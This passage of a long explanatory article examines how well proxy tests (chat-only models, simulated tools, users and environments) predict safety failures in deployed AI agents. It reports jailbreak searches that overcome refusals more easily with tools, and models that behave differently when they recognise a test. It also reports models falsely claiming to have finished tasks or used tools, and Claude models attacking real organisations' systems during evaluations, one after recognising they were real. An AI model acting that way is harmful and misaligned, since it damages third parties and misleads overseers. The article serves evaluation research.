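The scoring differed between settings, though. In chat, another model judged whether the answer was a refusal. With tools, the researchers checked whether the model had called a function needed for the harmful task, so harmful advice in prose counted as a refusal. This probably makes the effect of visible tools look smaller than it is, because the models had instructions to answer in prose. The design also can't show whether any tool would have the same effect, since the researchers always listed the harmful functions along with seven generic tools.

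Rodríguez and colleagues could still detect from the models' internal states that they registered the requests as harmful when tools were present, but the models refused only when this signal was stronger than in chat. Gupta and colleagues found that a related internal signal, associated with refusing, was weaker with tools in four of their five models. Restoring it to its chat level eliminated only 13 to 34 per cent of the unsafe calls in four models. In Gemma it eliminated 90 per cent, almost entirely because the model stopped calling tools. Developers therefore can't rely on an internal safety signal measured in chat to predict what an agent will do.

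Refusals were also easier to break with tools present. Rodríguez and colleagues took requests that a model refused both in chat and with tools, and ran the same automated prompt search, limited to 40 steps, against each refusal. For Llama-3.1-70B, the search overcame every refusal with tools and none in chat. For Qwen3-8B, it overcame 92 per cent with tools and 25 per cent in chat. For both Gemma models, it overcame a fifth to a quarter with tools and none in chat. Running this search only in chat would have made most of these models seem far more robust than they are with tools.

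### Why the two kinds of study disagree

Gringras reports that two common scaffolds leave safety scores almost unchanged, while Gupta and colleagues report that models often carry out requests they refuse in chat. Both can be right because they measure different things. Gringras scores the final answer to a question, and the tools available, such as a calculator, could do no harm. Gupta and colleagues score the tool call itself, with tools that could do serious damage if they were real.

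The studies also use different statistics. Gringras compares the overall share of safe answers with and without a scaffold, so failures that disappear offset new ones, while Gupta and colleagues count only the new ones. In Gupta and colleagues' data, Mistral-7B with tools made unsafe calls on 29 per cent of the harmful requests that it had refused in chat. Comparing overall rates would hide these failures, because Mistral complied with 56.5 per cent of all the harmful requests in chat but made unsafe calls on 35.4 per cent of them with tools. By that comparison, tools appear to make Mistral 21 points safer, and Gemma and Command R also appear safer. The comparison is also misleading because a model that calls no tool may still give harmful advice in its answer.

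If an agent answers questions with harmless tools and its scaffold passes each question on whole, its developer can treat stand-alone scores as a rough guide to the average, though not to the result for any particular model and topic. Developers of agents that can move money or open medical records have little reason to rely on a model's refusals in chat.

### What carries over and what needs the agent

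A failure found in a model tested alone is most likely to recur in an agent when the scaffold gives the model the whole request and passes on its answer unchanged. A false statement or biased answer should usually carry over to a simple loop, because the model does the same job in both settings. A jailbreak should also be more likely to carry over if it works consistently outside the agent and reaches the model as a user's message. But a critic may catch the failure, or a map-reduce scaffold may break up the wording that caused it.

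Willingness to help with a harmful request carries over less directly, because the model has to choose a suitable tool and use it correctly before anything happens in the world. In the study by Gupta and colleagues, it made an unsafe call on only 14 to 62 per cent of the requests it had complied with in chat. Even without an unsafe call, some of these failures would still matter in the agent, because the user would get the harmful text.

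Some agent failures can't occur when a model is tested alone, such as sending a file to the wrong person, skipping an approval or obeying instructions hidden in a web page. Testers can add the missing parts of the scaffold gradually.

| Added to the stand-alone model | Failures that can now appear |
|---|---|
| Descriptions of the tools | Choosing a harmful call after refusing in chat |
| Recorded messages and tool outputs | Answers changed by the task so far, or by instructions hidden in a tool's output |
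| The running scaffold | Errors that build up over many steps, or information lost between sub-agents |

The first addition takes little effort because the tools don't have to work. It alone produced unsafe calls in every model that Gupta and colleagues tested. A developer who has time for only one extra test should probably repeat the chat requests that the model refused, using the product's real tool descriptions and system prompt.

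The three studies of attacks and refusals each scored a single reply or call rather than running an agent through a whole task after a harmful request, so they are closer to offline driving tests than to online ones. If an agent had a 1 per cent chance of making an unsafe call at each step, and the steps were independent, it would make at least one such call in 39 per cent of 50-step tasks, although the rate measured in a single-step test would be 1 per cent.

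The steps won't be independent, so the true figure could be higher or lower. An agent that invents an approval at step 3 may still rely on it at step 30, or a tool may return an error message that leads the model to stop. A tester can find out which happens only by letting the agent run, usually with simulated tools to avoid sending real money.

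## Simulated users, tools and environments

An agent working through a whole task needs people to talk to and systems to act on. Testers usually have to simulate both, even when they use the deployed model or the candidate that will soon replace it. Another language model may play the customer, a program may return made-up bank balances, and an isolated network may replace the internet. These surroundings are then the proxy, and an unrealistic detail in them can cause a failure that would not happen in deployment or prevent one that would.

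### Restarting real conversations

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI method that estimates how often a new model will misbehave once people start using it. The method reuses what real users wrote, to avoid having to invent simulated users.

The team starts with recent ChatGPT conversations with the model already in use, after removing identifying details. It picks user messages at random and cuts each conversation off after the chosen message. The candidate model then writes the next reply. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that the team isn't yet tracking, and the team adds any that matter to its list. For each kind on the list, a language model with fixed instructions grades the replies, and the share it flags becomes the forecast. After the release, the same graders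 check real conversations with the new model, and the team compares the share flagged with the forecast.

Unlike falsification, deployment simulation samples ordinary conversations, so it can estimate a failure rate. Because the graders are the same before and after release, a change of grader can't explain a gap between forecast and outcome. But if a grader misses the same failure both times, the forecast still looks accurate, so the study measures how well the team predicted its graders' verdicts.

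The simulation covers only one reply per conversation. A new model might have led the earlier part of the conversation in a different direction, and its users might have reacted differently. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns didn't meaningfully improve the forecasts.

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from the releases of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including sexual content and false claims of having finished a task. They left out business customers, API users, conversations with attached files and people who hadn't agreed to let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, so their forecasts apply only to the remaining traffic.

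The team compared the forecasts with an existing OpenAI test, which uses real prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved and covers nine of the 20 kinds. For these nine, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases in 13 cases. Deployment simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of them (92 per cent), and the older test in 7 (54 per cent). Across all 20 kinds, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of such changes 84 per cent of the time.

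Three of the older test's six errors concerned extremist content. Neither the old nor the new model ever failed on those prompts, so the test predicted no change, while the real rate rose or fell by a factor of between 2.5 and 18. This is a real weakness of a fixed set of prompts, but the comparison counts it three times. In the other ten cases, the newer test was right nine times and the older test seven times.

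Across 60 combinations of release and misbehaviour, the forecast rates had a correlation of 0.91 with the real rates on a logarithmic scale. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the real rates vary widely (from about 2 to 322 per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4) and the common kinds of misbehaviour tend to remain common from one release to the next. On the published GPT-5.4 figures, the forecasts have a correlation of about 0.88 with the real rates, while reusing GPT-5.2's rates gives about 0.87.

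### The comparison that failed

Before looking at GPT-5.4's results, the team publicly registered the prediction that its forecasts would beat the assumption that nothing changes, meaning that each rate stays where it was with GPT-5.2. They scored both with a penalty that grows as the observed count becomes less probable under the forecast. If $K$ of $N$ replies misbehave and the forecast rate is $p$, the penalty is

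$$L(p) = -\frac{1}{N}\left[K \ln p + (N-K)\ln(1-p)\right].$$

The forecasts had a lower penalty for 11 of the 20 kinds, but their average penalty was slightly higher. The test gave a p-value of 0.66, so it did not support the prediction.

| Misbehaviour | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.2 in use | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 65.0 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent crime | 15.9 | 25.0 | 15.9 |
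| Hateful content | 25.1 | 17.9 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 267.7 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 11.0 | 35.2 |

The rate of lying about tools tripled, and the simulation predicted nearly all of the increase. It was badly wrong about calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast implied a large drop, but the behavior became three times as common, about 21 times the forecast rate.

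Many rates hardly changed between the two releases, which makes the old rate hard to improve on as a prediction. Where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecast was closer than the old rate for 8 of 11 kinds of misbehaviour, compared with 3 of 9 where it changed less. The overall result also depends heavily on a few common kinds. Excluding calculator hacking would still have left the forecasts slightly less accurate overall than the old rates, but excluding fabricated facts instead would have made them more accurate.

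The team did better on its second prediction, that the forecasts would beat estimates based on the older set of prompts. The p-value was 0.047, but Williams and colleagues say this result should not count as confirmation. Their first forecasts, registered on 6 March 2026, before the release, did not significantly beat either alternative. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts in April, after the release but before anyone on the team had seen the outcomes. After seeing the outcomes, they corrected two errors of their own, and both corrections made the results less favourable to deployment simulation.

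OpenAI evaluated its own forecasts in all of this work. It trained the models, built the simulation and the graders, and holds the private conversations, so outsiders can't check the numbers directly. To the team's credit, the paper reports a failed prediction and mistakes that had made the method look better, but the evidence would be stronger if another organisation had done the grading.

Outsiders can try a less accurate version of this method with public data. When the team used 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. These forecasts picked the better of two models 63.9 per cent of the time, which is above chance but a poor basis for a release decision.

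Neither version reveals much about very rare failures. A sample of one million conversations has about a 90 per cent chance of missing a failure that occurs once in 10 million. The audit for new kinds of misbehaviour has a similar limit. It found none in GPT-5.4's real conversations, but the team expected to detect only those that occur in at least about 3 replies per 100,000. The only misbehaviour the method has been shown to catch is calculator hacking. The team ran that audit after GPT-5.1's release, but it would have found the problem beforehand.

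### Environment and conversations as sources of error

The forecast can be wrong because the simulated environment differs from the real one, or because people talk to the new model about different things. The team separated these much as the small-car experiments separated sensing from motion, by changing one at a time. Let $r(A \to B)$ be the rate at which model $A$ misbehaves when it continues conversations that people began with model $B$, and let $r(A)$ be its rate in real use. For GPT-5.4, the ratio of the forecast to the real rate splits into two factors:

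$$\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4)} = \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r(5.4)} \times \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}.$$

The first factor compares GPT-5.4 in simulation with GPT-5.4 in use, on conversations from the same release, so any difference comes from the environment, such as tools that respond differently. The second factor keeps the environment the same and changes only the source of the conversations.

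The environment was the main source of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The forecast for calculator hacking was off by a factor of about 21, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight. The team suspects that its system for generating replies differed from the one that serves customers and says it has since fixed the problem.

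The two factors can also cancel. If the environment halves a rate and the older conversations double it, the forecast is right only by coincidence and may fail at the next release. An accurate forecast is therefore weak evidence that the environment is faithful. A developer can measure the environment's effect on a new model only after people have used that model, but can measure it on the current model at any time. Doing so before each release should reveal a badly broken environment.

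Real rates also change over time. For the median kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more from week to week within one release than between one release and the next. Some of this variation comes from changes to the system prompt, which OpenAI can update at any time. Williams and colleagues drew conversations from a long period and now think that using the most recent ones might have given better forecasts.

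### Tools that a program imitates

Tools are the hardest part of the environment to copy. An agent that edits code may make hundreds of tool calls, each depending on files, accounts and network services that have changed since the original conversation. Running an unreleased model on the real systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Testers therefore often have a language model read each tool call and invent a response.

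Ruan, Dong and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023 with a system called ToolEmu. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) report in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* that the safest agent in the ToolEmu study failed 23.9 per cent of its tests, and that reviewers accepted 68.8 per cent of the failures as real-world risks. By that judgement, almost a third were false alarms. The reviewers judged only plausibility, however, and measuring a transfer rate would require running the same tests on real tools. Reviewing the failures also cannot reveal any that the imitation tools prevented.

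OpenAI measured realism differently, on about 120,000 sessions in which its employees had used Codex, its coding agent. One language model imitated the tools, and another compared the real and simulated continuations of each session and tried to pick the real one. It picked wrongly 11.6 per cent of the time when the first model had no help. The error rate rose to 49.5 per cent, close to chance, when the first model could consult the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only versions of network services.

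The team had tuned the imitator and the guesser against each other over eight rounds, and both were based on GPT-5.4, so another judge might spot clues that GPT-5.4 overlooks. The team also tested whether simulated tools provoke the same behaviour as real use, and GPT-5.4 misbehaved at similar rates with simulated tools and in real internal use. The paper forecasts misbehaviour rates for GPT-5.5, a later model, but doesn't compare them with real ones.

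*MCP-Persona* (2026) compares simulated tools directly with real ones. The researchers wrote ordinary code to simulate all 14 tools from Lark, a workplace app, and tested it on 50 recorded interactions, half of which had failed. For each interaction, they rebuilt the real tool's state and gave it to the simulated tool, so that only the tools' logic could differ. The responses were roughly three times as similar to the real ones as those of a baseline simulator, which tended to return generic error messages instead of Lark's specific ones. The test compared only the text of the responses and did not measure an agent's next step, which may depend on the specific message.

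*Gecko* (2026) reports how well a language model could judge whether an agent had completed its task, using records from real or simulated tools. The model wrongly marked 3.3 per cent of successes as failures with real tools and 8.7 per cent with simulated ones. It recognised 87.5 per cent of failures in both cases.

Simulated tools can also hide failures completely. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026) describes four silent faults in a sandbox for testing whether agents stray from their instructions. When an agent phrased a query in a way the sandbox did not recognise, it received an empty list, as if nobody matched. When it misspelled a field name, the sandbox ignored the filter and returned the entire database. Every request about a portfolio returned the same plausible figures, so the agent couldn't notice its own mistakes. A broader search always returned the 50 most compliant records,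 so the agent could never reach the people it was supposed to leave alone.

The last fault guaranteed a pass on the behaviour under test. No failing test revealed it, and the researchers found it only by looking for ways the sandbox might be protecting the agent. They invalidated six pilot runs and discarded 45 more. They now run 15 checks on the sandbox and recommend attacking a simulated tool before collecting data with it. These checks are worth the effort because a sandbox that blocks a failure produces the same record as an agent that avoids it.

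### A bank that stops at the tool boundary

Nubank, a Brazilian bank, tests each new version of its customer-service agent with simulated customers and tools before real customers use it. In *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026), a language model plays a customer with a particular problem and writing style, and a simulator answers the agent's tool calls in place of the bank's systems. The agent chooses its own replies and tool calls. Two of the paper's authors work for the company that makes the simulator.

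The team checked the simulator on four versions of an agent that handles card deliveries. For each version, it compared 250 simulated conversations with 1,000 real ones, using the same five automated checks, such as whether the agent had mishandled a request for a new card. The versions' average scores in simulation and in real use had a correlation of 0.74. Simulated scores ranked the best and worst versions correctly but reversed the order of the middle two.

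Four versions are too few to establish much, since two unrelated sets of four scores would correlate at least that strongly, positively or negatively, about a quarter of the time. The result from a simpler simulator, in which language models played the customer and the tools without any planned scenarios, is more informative. That simulator rated the version that did best in reality as the worst, so a developer using it would probably have discarded the best agent.

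Simulated customers also talked much more than real ones. They used 50 words or fewer in only 22 per cent of conversations, compared with 89 per cent for real customers. Seven experts read 100 conversations, half of them simulated, and correctly identified 84 per cent of the real ones and 70 per cent of the simulated ones.

Nubank uses the simulator only to choose which versions to test in live trials. The simulated conversations don't need to be realistic for this, as long as better agents score higher. In one of two trials, a new agent developed with the simulator's help raised the share of customers who didn't ask for a human by 4.9 percentage points and made customers much more satisfied. In the other, replacing the agent's model raised that share by 8.8 points and left satisfaction about the same.

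However, the trials don't test how well the simulator predicts results with customers. The first compared a new agent with an older one that handled fewer kinds of request, so the gain could have come from many changes. More importantly, the versions that the simulator rejected never reached customers, so nobody knows how many of those rejections were false alarms.

Alcobaça and colleagues acknowledge that in the simulation, tools that change something, such as ordering a new card, only return invented answers. The simulation therefore can't show whether calling the right tool with the right details would actually replace the card. It also can't reveal a slow response, a fault in the bank's own software, a record that fails to save or a side effect on another system. It did catch failed tool calls, and a serving configuration that couldn't process tool calls at all, before any customer encountered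 either.

### Customers who are too easy

Simulated customers in research benchmarks have similar faults. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 language models playing customers with 451 people doing the same 165 tasks with the same agent. The tasks came from τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles shop and airline requests. The simulated customers were more alike than the people, volunteered more information at the start and pushed back less when something went wrong. Many gave the agent better ratings than people did. These differences could change how often the agent succeeded.

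Simulated customers can make agents look better or worse than they are. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for τ-bench's retail tasks. Simulated customers overstated the agents' performance on moderately difficult tasks, which would mean missed failures, but understated it on the hardest ones. On a hard task, a real person may notice that the agent is confused and help it, although this is only a guess. A tester therefore can't correct for the simulated customer by subtracting a fixed amount from the score.

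The simulated customers were also worse substitutes for some people than for others, and worst for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English. An agent that handles these speakers badly could pass a test with simulated customers but fail many real ones. A developer who knows who its customers are can check for this with a few dozen conversations with real people from each group, which takes far less work than replacing the simulation.

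### When a model recognises a test

A model may also be able to tell a simulated test from ordinary use. This is test recognition, which researchers usually call evaluation awareness. A driving system may steer differently because simulated images look different, but it doesn't ordinarily work out that it is in a test and adjust its behaviour for that reason. A language model can do so, because prompts and files often contain clues that it is being tested. AISI mentioned this possibility as the main limitation of its Astra test.

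The bias depends on how the model behaves when it recognises the test. Let $q$ be the share of test runs that the model recognises, $f_r$ its failure rate in those runs and $f_u$ its failure rate in the others. The test then measures

$$q f_r + (1-q) f_u.$$

If ordinary users rarely look like testers, the real failure rate is close to $f_u$. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, then $f_r < f_u$ and the test underestimates the real rate. A model that treats the test as a game in which nothing matters has $f_r > f_u$, so the test produces false alarms.

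Williams and colleagues showed a separate copy of GPT-5.2 complete records and asked whether each came from a test. It classified 98.9 to 100 per cent of the records from conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4 per cent of real conversations. The clues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. In 1.2 to 26.8 per cent of runs on alignment tests, which check for behaviour such as deception and cheating, the model wrote unprompted in its reasoning that it was in a test. It did so in 0.018 per cent of real conversations.

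These figures give very different limits on the bias. If the model recognises a test only when it says so in writing, it recognised the test in 26.8 per cent of runs. Even if it never failed in those runs, the real failure rate would be at most 1/(1 − 0.268), or about 1.4, times the measured one. If it recognises 99 per cent of tests, the real rate could be 100 times the measured one. Neither limit is reliable, because a model can recognise a test without writing it down, and a copy's answer to a direct question shows only that the clues are there. Both limits also assume that the recognised and unrecognised runs were otherwise equally likely to fail.

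Deployment simulation reduces the problem because its prompts come from real users. All three measures of recognition in the simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of the rates in real ones. This is probably the method's clearest advantage over conventional tests, and it doesn't depend on whether the forecasts are more accurate than last release's rates.

Smaller models recognise tests less reliably. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, asked 37 open-weight models to sort 500 chat conversations into tests and real use. The best, Qwen3-14B, had an AUROC of 0.714, where 0.5 is guessing, and 24 of the 37 did better than chance. People had scored 0.819 in a 2025 study by Needham and colleagues. A second set of prompts paired test-like formats with real purposes and realistic formats with test purposes. On these, the best model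 scored only 0.622, and several that had done well fell below chance because they had been recognising the format of a benchmark rather than its purpose.

The same study gave 35 models harmful requests with different descriptions of the situation. On average, the models complied with 18.0 per cent of the original requests. Adding that a grader would assess the answer lowered this to 13.2 per cent, as one would expect if models behave better in tests. But adding that the situation was real also lowered it, to 12.2 per cent. Describing the situation as hypothetical made little difference on average, though it raised compliance by 30 percentage points in one model.

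Nayan and colleagues describe safety scores from tests as optimistic upper limits. Mentioning a grader made models more careful, which fits that description, but mentioning a real situation did too. An unrealistic test can therefore make a model look less safe than it is in use. To find out whether a test overstates or understates a particular model's safety, a tester has to change the clues, keep the request the same, and compare the results.

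### Real systems taken for simulated ones

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed tests in which its models had been told that their environment was simulated when it was real. According to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company reviewed 141,006 test runs after OpenAI reported that its models had broken out of a test environment. It found six runs in which a Claude model had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations.

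In the tests, a model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that ran the environment. Anthropic adds that realistic details are common in such exercises, so a model couldn't conclude from a realistic target alone that it had left the simulation.

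| Model | Runs | What happened | Reaction to signs that the systems were real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data | Recognised in all four runs that the system was real, and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems | Considered that the internet might be real, then concluded that it was in a simulation |
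| Internal research model | 1 | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Concluded that the target was real, and stopped |

Mythos 5's reasoning shows how a model can explain away evidence that its environment is real. Early in the run, it noted that publishing the package on the real internet would be an attack and "NOT okay". It then decided that the environment was staged, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026 and partly because it did not recognise the organisations that certified its connections as secure, although they were genuine. It never reconsidered, and when automated scanners began installing the package, it took them for part of the exercise.

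Most of these actions would have been acceptable inside a working simulation, where attacking the target was the assignment. Anthropic concludes that whether an action is harmful can depend on how the model understands its situation, and that the model's understanding was wrong in these runs. A test in which the model correctly believes that nothing is real therefore shows what the model can do, but may be weaker evidence of what it would do to systems it knows are real. The Opus runs are the exception, because the model continued after recognising the real company, and in two of them it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise.

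Only the newest of the three models stopped on its own. Anthropic notes that this is consistent with newer models behaving better, but that the incidents were not a controlled comparison and it would need more tests to be confident. Each model was in a different situation, which could equally explain the difference. Six in 141,006 runs is also not a failure rate, because Anthropic doesn't say how many of those runs had a working connection.

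The models also ran without the classifiers and monitoring that Anthropic uses for its public products. The company says these safeguards would have blocked the behaviour, but its account includes no measurement of this.

Anthropic first called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. By the end of August, after AISI reported that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in a test that deliberately gave it internet access, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* attributed the incidents to poor operational security and two alignment issues: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions. In September, Anthropic described the motivated reasoning as a tendency to disregard or misinterpret evidence that the model was on the real internet.

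The review had missed some runs, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* reported that these contained a fourth incident, from January, with an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate for an initial eight weeks, with access to Anthropic's staff and to records from outside the period of the incidents.

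Anthropic suggests that testers check every route to the internet before a run, watch the logs during it, and state in the prompt which systems are in scope. It thinks that stating the scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet.

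## Conditions under which a proxy failure counts as evidence

If an agent skips an approval while serving a simulated customer, its developer will want to know whether it could do the same with a real one. A tester who can't run the same input on the target has to argue from the proxy instead, and the argument needs five premises:

1. The failure recurs when the tester repeats the input on the proxy, and the judge scored it correctly.
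2. Its cause lies in a part that the proxy and the target share.
3. The input can reach that part in the target.
4. No other layer of the target stops the failure before it does harm.
5. No layer of the target changes how the shared part behaves.

If all five premises hold, the target can fail. A tester can only judge how likely each one is. If each is 90 per cent likely, given that the ones above it are true, the chance that all five hold is 59 per cent. If four are 95 per cent likely and one is only 30 per cent likely, the chance falls to 24 per cent, so it makes sense to work on the most doubtful premise first.

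If a premise is false, the proxy's failure no longer supports the conclusion that the target will fail, but this isn't evidence that the target is safe. The target may still fail on the same input for a different reason, as the car in Concord did when its planner wavered in one run and its detector lost the pedestrian in another.

### Objections to the premises, and tests that could settle them

A search that tries thousands of inputs will produce some flukes and scoring errors. Suppose a system fails on 20 of 10,000 inputs, and the judge catches them all but wrongly flags one harmless result in 200. The tester then gets about 70 reported failures, of which 50 are mistakes. The tester can re-run each reported failure and ask a person who hasn't seen the first verdict to score the new results. A failure that doesn't recur in 20 runs may still be real, because 20 clean runs are compatible with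 a failure rate of up to 14 per cent. But a failure the tester can't reproduce is hard to investigate, since the tests of the other premises depend on making it appear and disappear.

A repeatable failure may still come from something only the proxy has, because a simulator with a bug can give the same wrong result every time. The tester can check for this by replacing one suspect part at a time, as Lambertenghi and colleagues did with the small model car. A failure that persists through every replacement probably comes from a part the target shares.

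This premise is easiest to defend for a stripped model, which has the product's weights if the checkpoints match, and hardest for a surrogate model, which shares no part with the target that a tester could isolate. Without access to the target, a tester can only check whether the same weakness appears in several unrelated models and whether new prompts using the same trick also work.

Even a weakness in the target's own weights does harm only if something can trigger it. A test might use an input that could not occur in deployment, such as a simulated pedestrian who changes direction faster than a person can, or text in a part of the conversation that only the developer can write to. To check whether a user could trigger a chatbot's failure, the developer can submit the input through the product as a user would and check the logs to see what reached the model. For driving, the tester can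 look for similar movements in recorded traffic. A failure that nobody could trigger before may become dangerous if the product changes, for example if a company connects its chatbot to e-mail and gives strangers a new route to the model.

Developers often respond first that another layer will stop the failure. Testers can check this by replaying the failure with that layer switched on, then having someone attack the layer itself. CAISI's testers had to do this before they recognised that the flaws in ChatGPT Agent were serious. The target can still fail even if the layer works most of the time. If a filter misses 1 per cent of attempts and the attempts are independent, someone who tries 300 times has a 95 per cent chance of getting through at least once, unless the developer closes the account first.

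A layer can also prevent a failure by changing what the model answers. A system prompt or a list of tools can do this, whereas a filter that blocks a harmful answer leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. The tester can add the missing layers to the proxy one at a time and re-run the failing input equally often after each addition. Five layers give 32 combinations, and some layers may matter only together, so a tester who adds them in a single order may attribute the change to the wrong one. The model may also answer differently if it recognises a test, so the tester should also vary the clues that a test is under way.

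A run on the target tests all the premises at once, but if the failure doesn't appear, that result is hard to interpret on its own. The failure may be rare, a filter may have blocked it, or the target may lack the cause. If only a filter prevented the failure, it could return when someone gets past the filter or the company replaces it.

### Why a pass supports less than a failure

A tester can show that a target can fail by finding one route from an input to a harm, but would have to rule out every route to show that it can't, including routes that pass through parts the proxy lacks or start from inputs nobody tried.

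Suppose a deployed system has ten parts, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of causing a failure on a given input. The system fails 9.6 per cent of the time. A proxy that contains four of the parts passes the test. If those four also work in the target, the other six still cause a failure 5.9 per cent of the time, so the pass rules out less than half of the risk. If the proxy had failed and the tester had traced the failure to one of the four shared parts, the target would almost certainly fail too, unless another layer intervened.

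For any single input, a pass can be as informative as a failure. In the Concord tests, the likelihood ratio was about 4.7 for a simulated failure and 0.2 for a simulated pass, so a failure raised the odds of a real failure by about the same factor as a pass lowered them. Passes and failures differ in how informative they are only when they are used to support general claims about what the target can or can't do.

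A pass carries over best when the proxy differs from the product only in lacking its protections. If a model without filters can't break into a simulated network, adding filters won't enable it to. The pass is good evidence about the product's abilities on that network, provided the testers gave the model tools and instructions as good as an attacker would. It is weaker evidence about behaviour that the product's own layers can cause, such as citing a bad web page.

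### Transportability

Researchers in medicine and economics face a similar problem when they want to apply an experiment on one group of people to another. Pearl and Bareinboim (2015) formalize this problem in *External Validity*. They call a result transportable if researchers can carry over a causal effect, learned in experiments on one population, to another that they can only observe. Testers are often in this position, because they can experiment freely on the proxy but may only be able to watch the target through its logs.

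The method starts with a causal diagram, in which an arrow runs from each cause to its effect. The researchers then add a marker, $S$, with arrows to everything that may work differently in the two populations, making it a selection diagram. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) describes the task as deciding whether the populations' similarities override their differences.

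Suppose a tester chooses the position, $X$, of an obstacle on a bend that a car is approaching. In the causal diagram, an arrow runs from $X$ to $Z$, the time the software takes to detect the obstacle, and another from $Z$ to $Y$, whether the car hits it. $S$, which marks differences between the simulated and real systems, has an arrow to $Z$ because the simulated sensor is cleaner than the real one. There is no arrow from $S$ to $Y$ because we assume that the simulated and real cars respond in the same way once they have detected the obstacle. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012) includes a diagram of this type, in which two populations differ in how $Z$ depends on $X$.

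Let $P$ stand for probabilities in simulation and $P^*$ for probabilities on the real car, and let $do(x)$ mean that the tester sets $X$ to $x$ instead of merely observing it. For this diagram, the collision rate on the real car is

$$P^*(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z)\,P^*(z \mid x).$$

The simulator gives the chance of a collision for each detection time, and recordings from the real car show how often each detection time occurs. Suppose the simulated car hits the obstacle in 1 per cent of runs with prompt detection and 40 per cent of runs with late detection, and detection is late in 2 per cent of simulated runs. The simulated collision rate is then 1.8 per cent. If detection on the real car is late on 20 per cent of approaches, the formula predicts a real collision rate of 8.8 per cent, without requiring any real crashes.

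The general condition in *The Do-Calculus Revisited* is that researchers can use a fixed set of rules, called the do-calculus, to rewrite the unknown quantity until $S$ appears only in terms that don't involve an experiment. The formula above meets this condition because its experimental term comes entirely from simulation, and the difference between the cars enters only through detection times, which a tester can observe. The definition of transportability requires every causal model that fits the diagram and the data to give the same answer, so if two such models predict different collision rates, the result isn't transportable.

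The calculation is valid only if the diagram is correct. If the real car's brakes are also weaker than the simulated ones, $S$ needs an arrow to $Y$, and the formula no longer holds. Rain can both delay detection and lengthen the braking distance, so a tester who simulates only dry roads would underestimate how often late detection leads to a collision. The tester would have to add the weather to the diagram and measure it. The simulation also has to include some late detections. The small car's simulated sensor data were too clean to produce the late detections that occurred in reality, so a tester would have to delay detection on purpose to learn the effects of the delay.

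For a stripped model, $S$ has an arrow to the last step, whether a harmful answer reaches the user, which gives the filter calculation. Surrogate models are the hardest case because two models from different companies differ in their weights, training data and safety training, so $S$ would need an arrow to nearly everything, and nobody can yet draw a reliable causal diagram of what happens inside a language model. Pearl and Bareinboim's procedures are still useful here because researchers can apply them before collecting any data. A tester who finds that a planned proxy test couldn't support the intended claim can spend the money on testing the target instead.

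### From "can fail" to "how often"

Testers who can't draw a convincing diagram can still estimate the target's failure rate if they can run some tests on it. Usually they can afford only a few, but they can run thousands on the proxy. They can combine the two in one estimate:

$$\hat p_T = \bar T_n + k\,(\bar P_N - \bar P_n).$$

Here $\bar T_n$ is the share of $n$ paired tests that the target fails, and $\bar P_n$ is the share of the same tests that the proxy fails. $\bar P_N$ is the proxy's failure rate on a much larger set of $N$ tests drawn in the same way. The tester chooses the number $k$.

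The term in brackets corrects for luck in sampling. A small random sample of tests may be harder or easier than usual, and the proxy's failure rate on it then differs from its rate on the large set. If both sets are random samples from the same source, the bracket is zero on average, so the proxy's own errors don't bias the estimate, whatever fixed value the tester chooses for $k$. A poor choice of $k$ can still make the estimate less precise.

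Suppose that a tester runs 200 paired tests with these results.

| | Target fails | Target passes | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy fails | 6 | 11 | 17 |
| Proxy passes | 1 | 182 | 183 |
| Tests | 7 | 193 | 200 |

The tester runs 10,000 more tests on the proxy alone, and it fails 8 per cent of them. It failed 8.5 per cent of the paired tests, so those were probably slightly harder than average. The next table gives four estimates of the target's failure rate. The standard error is roughly how far an estimate typically falls from its average when the whole exercise is repeated.

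| Estimate | Failure rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy alone, 10,000 tests | 8.0% | 0.3 points |
| Target alone, 200 tests | 3.5% | 1.3 points |
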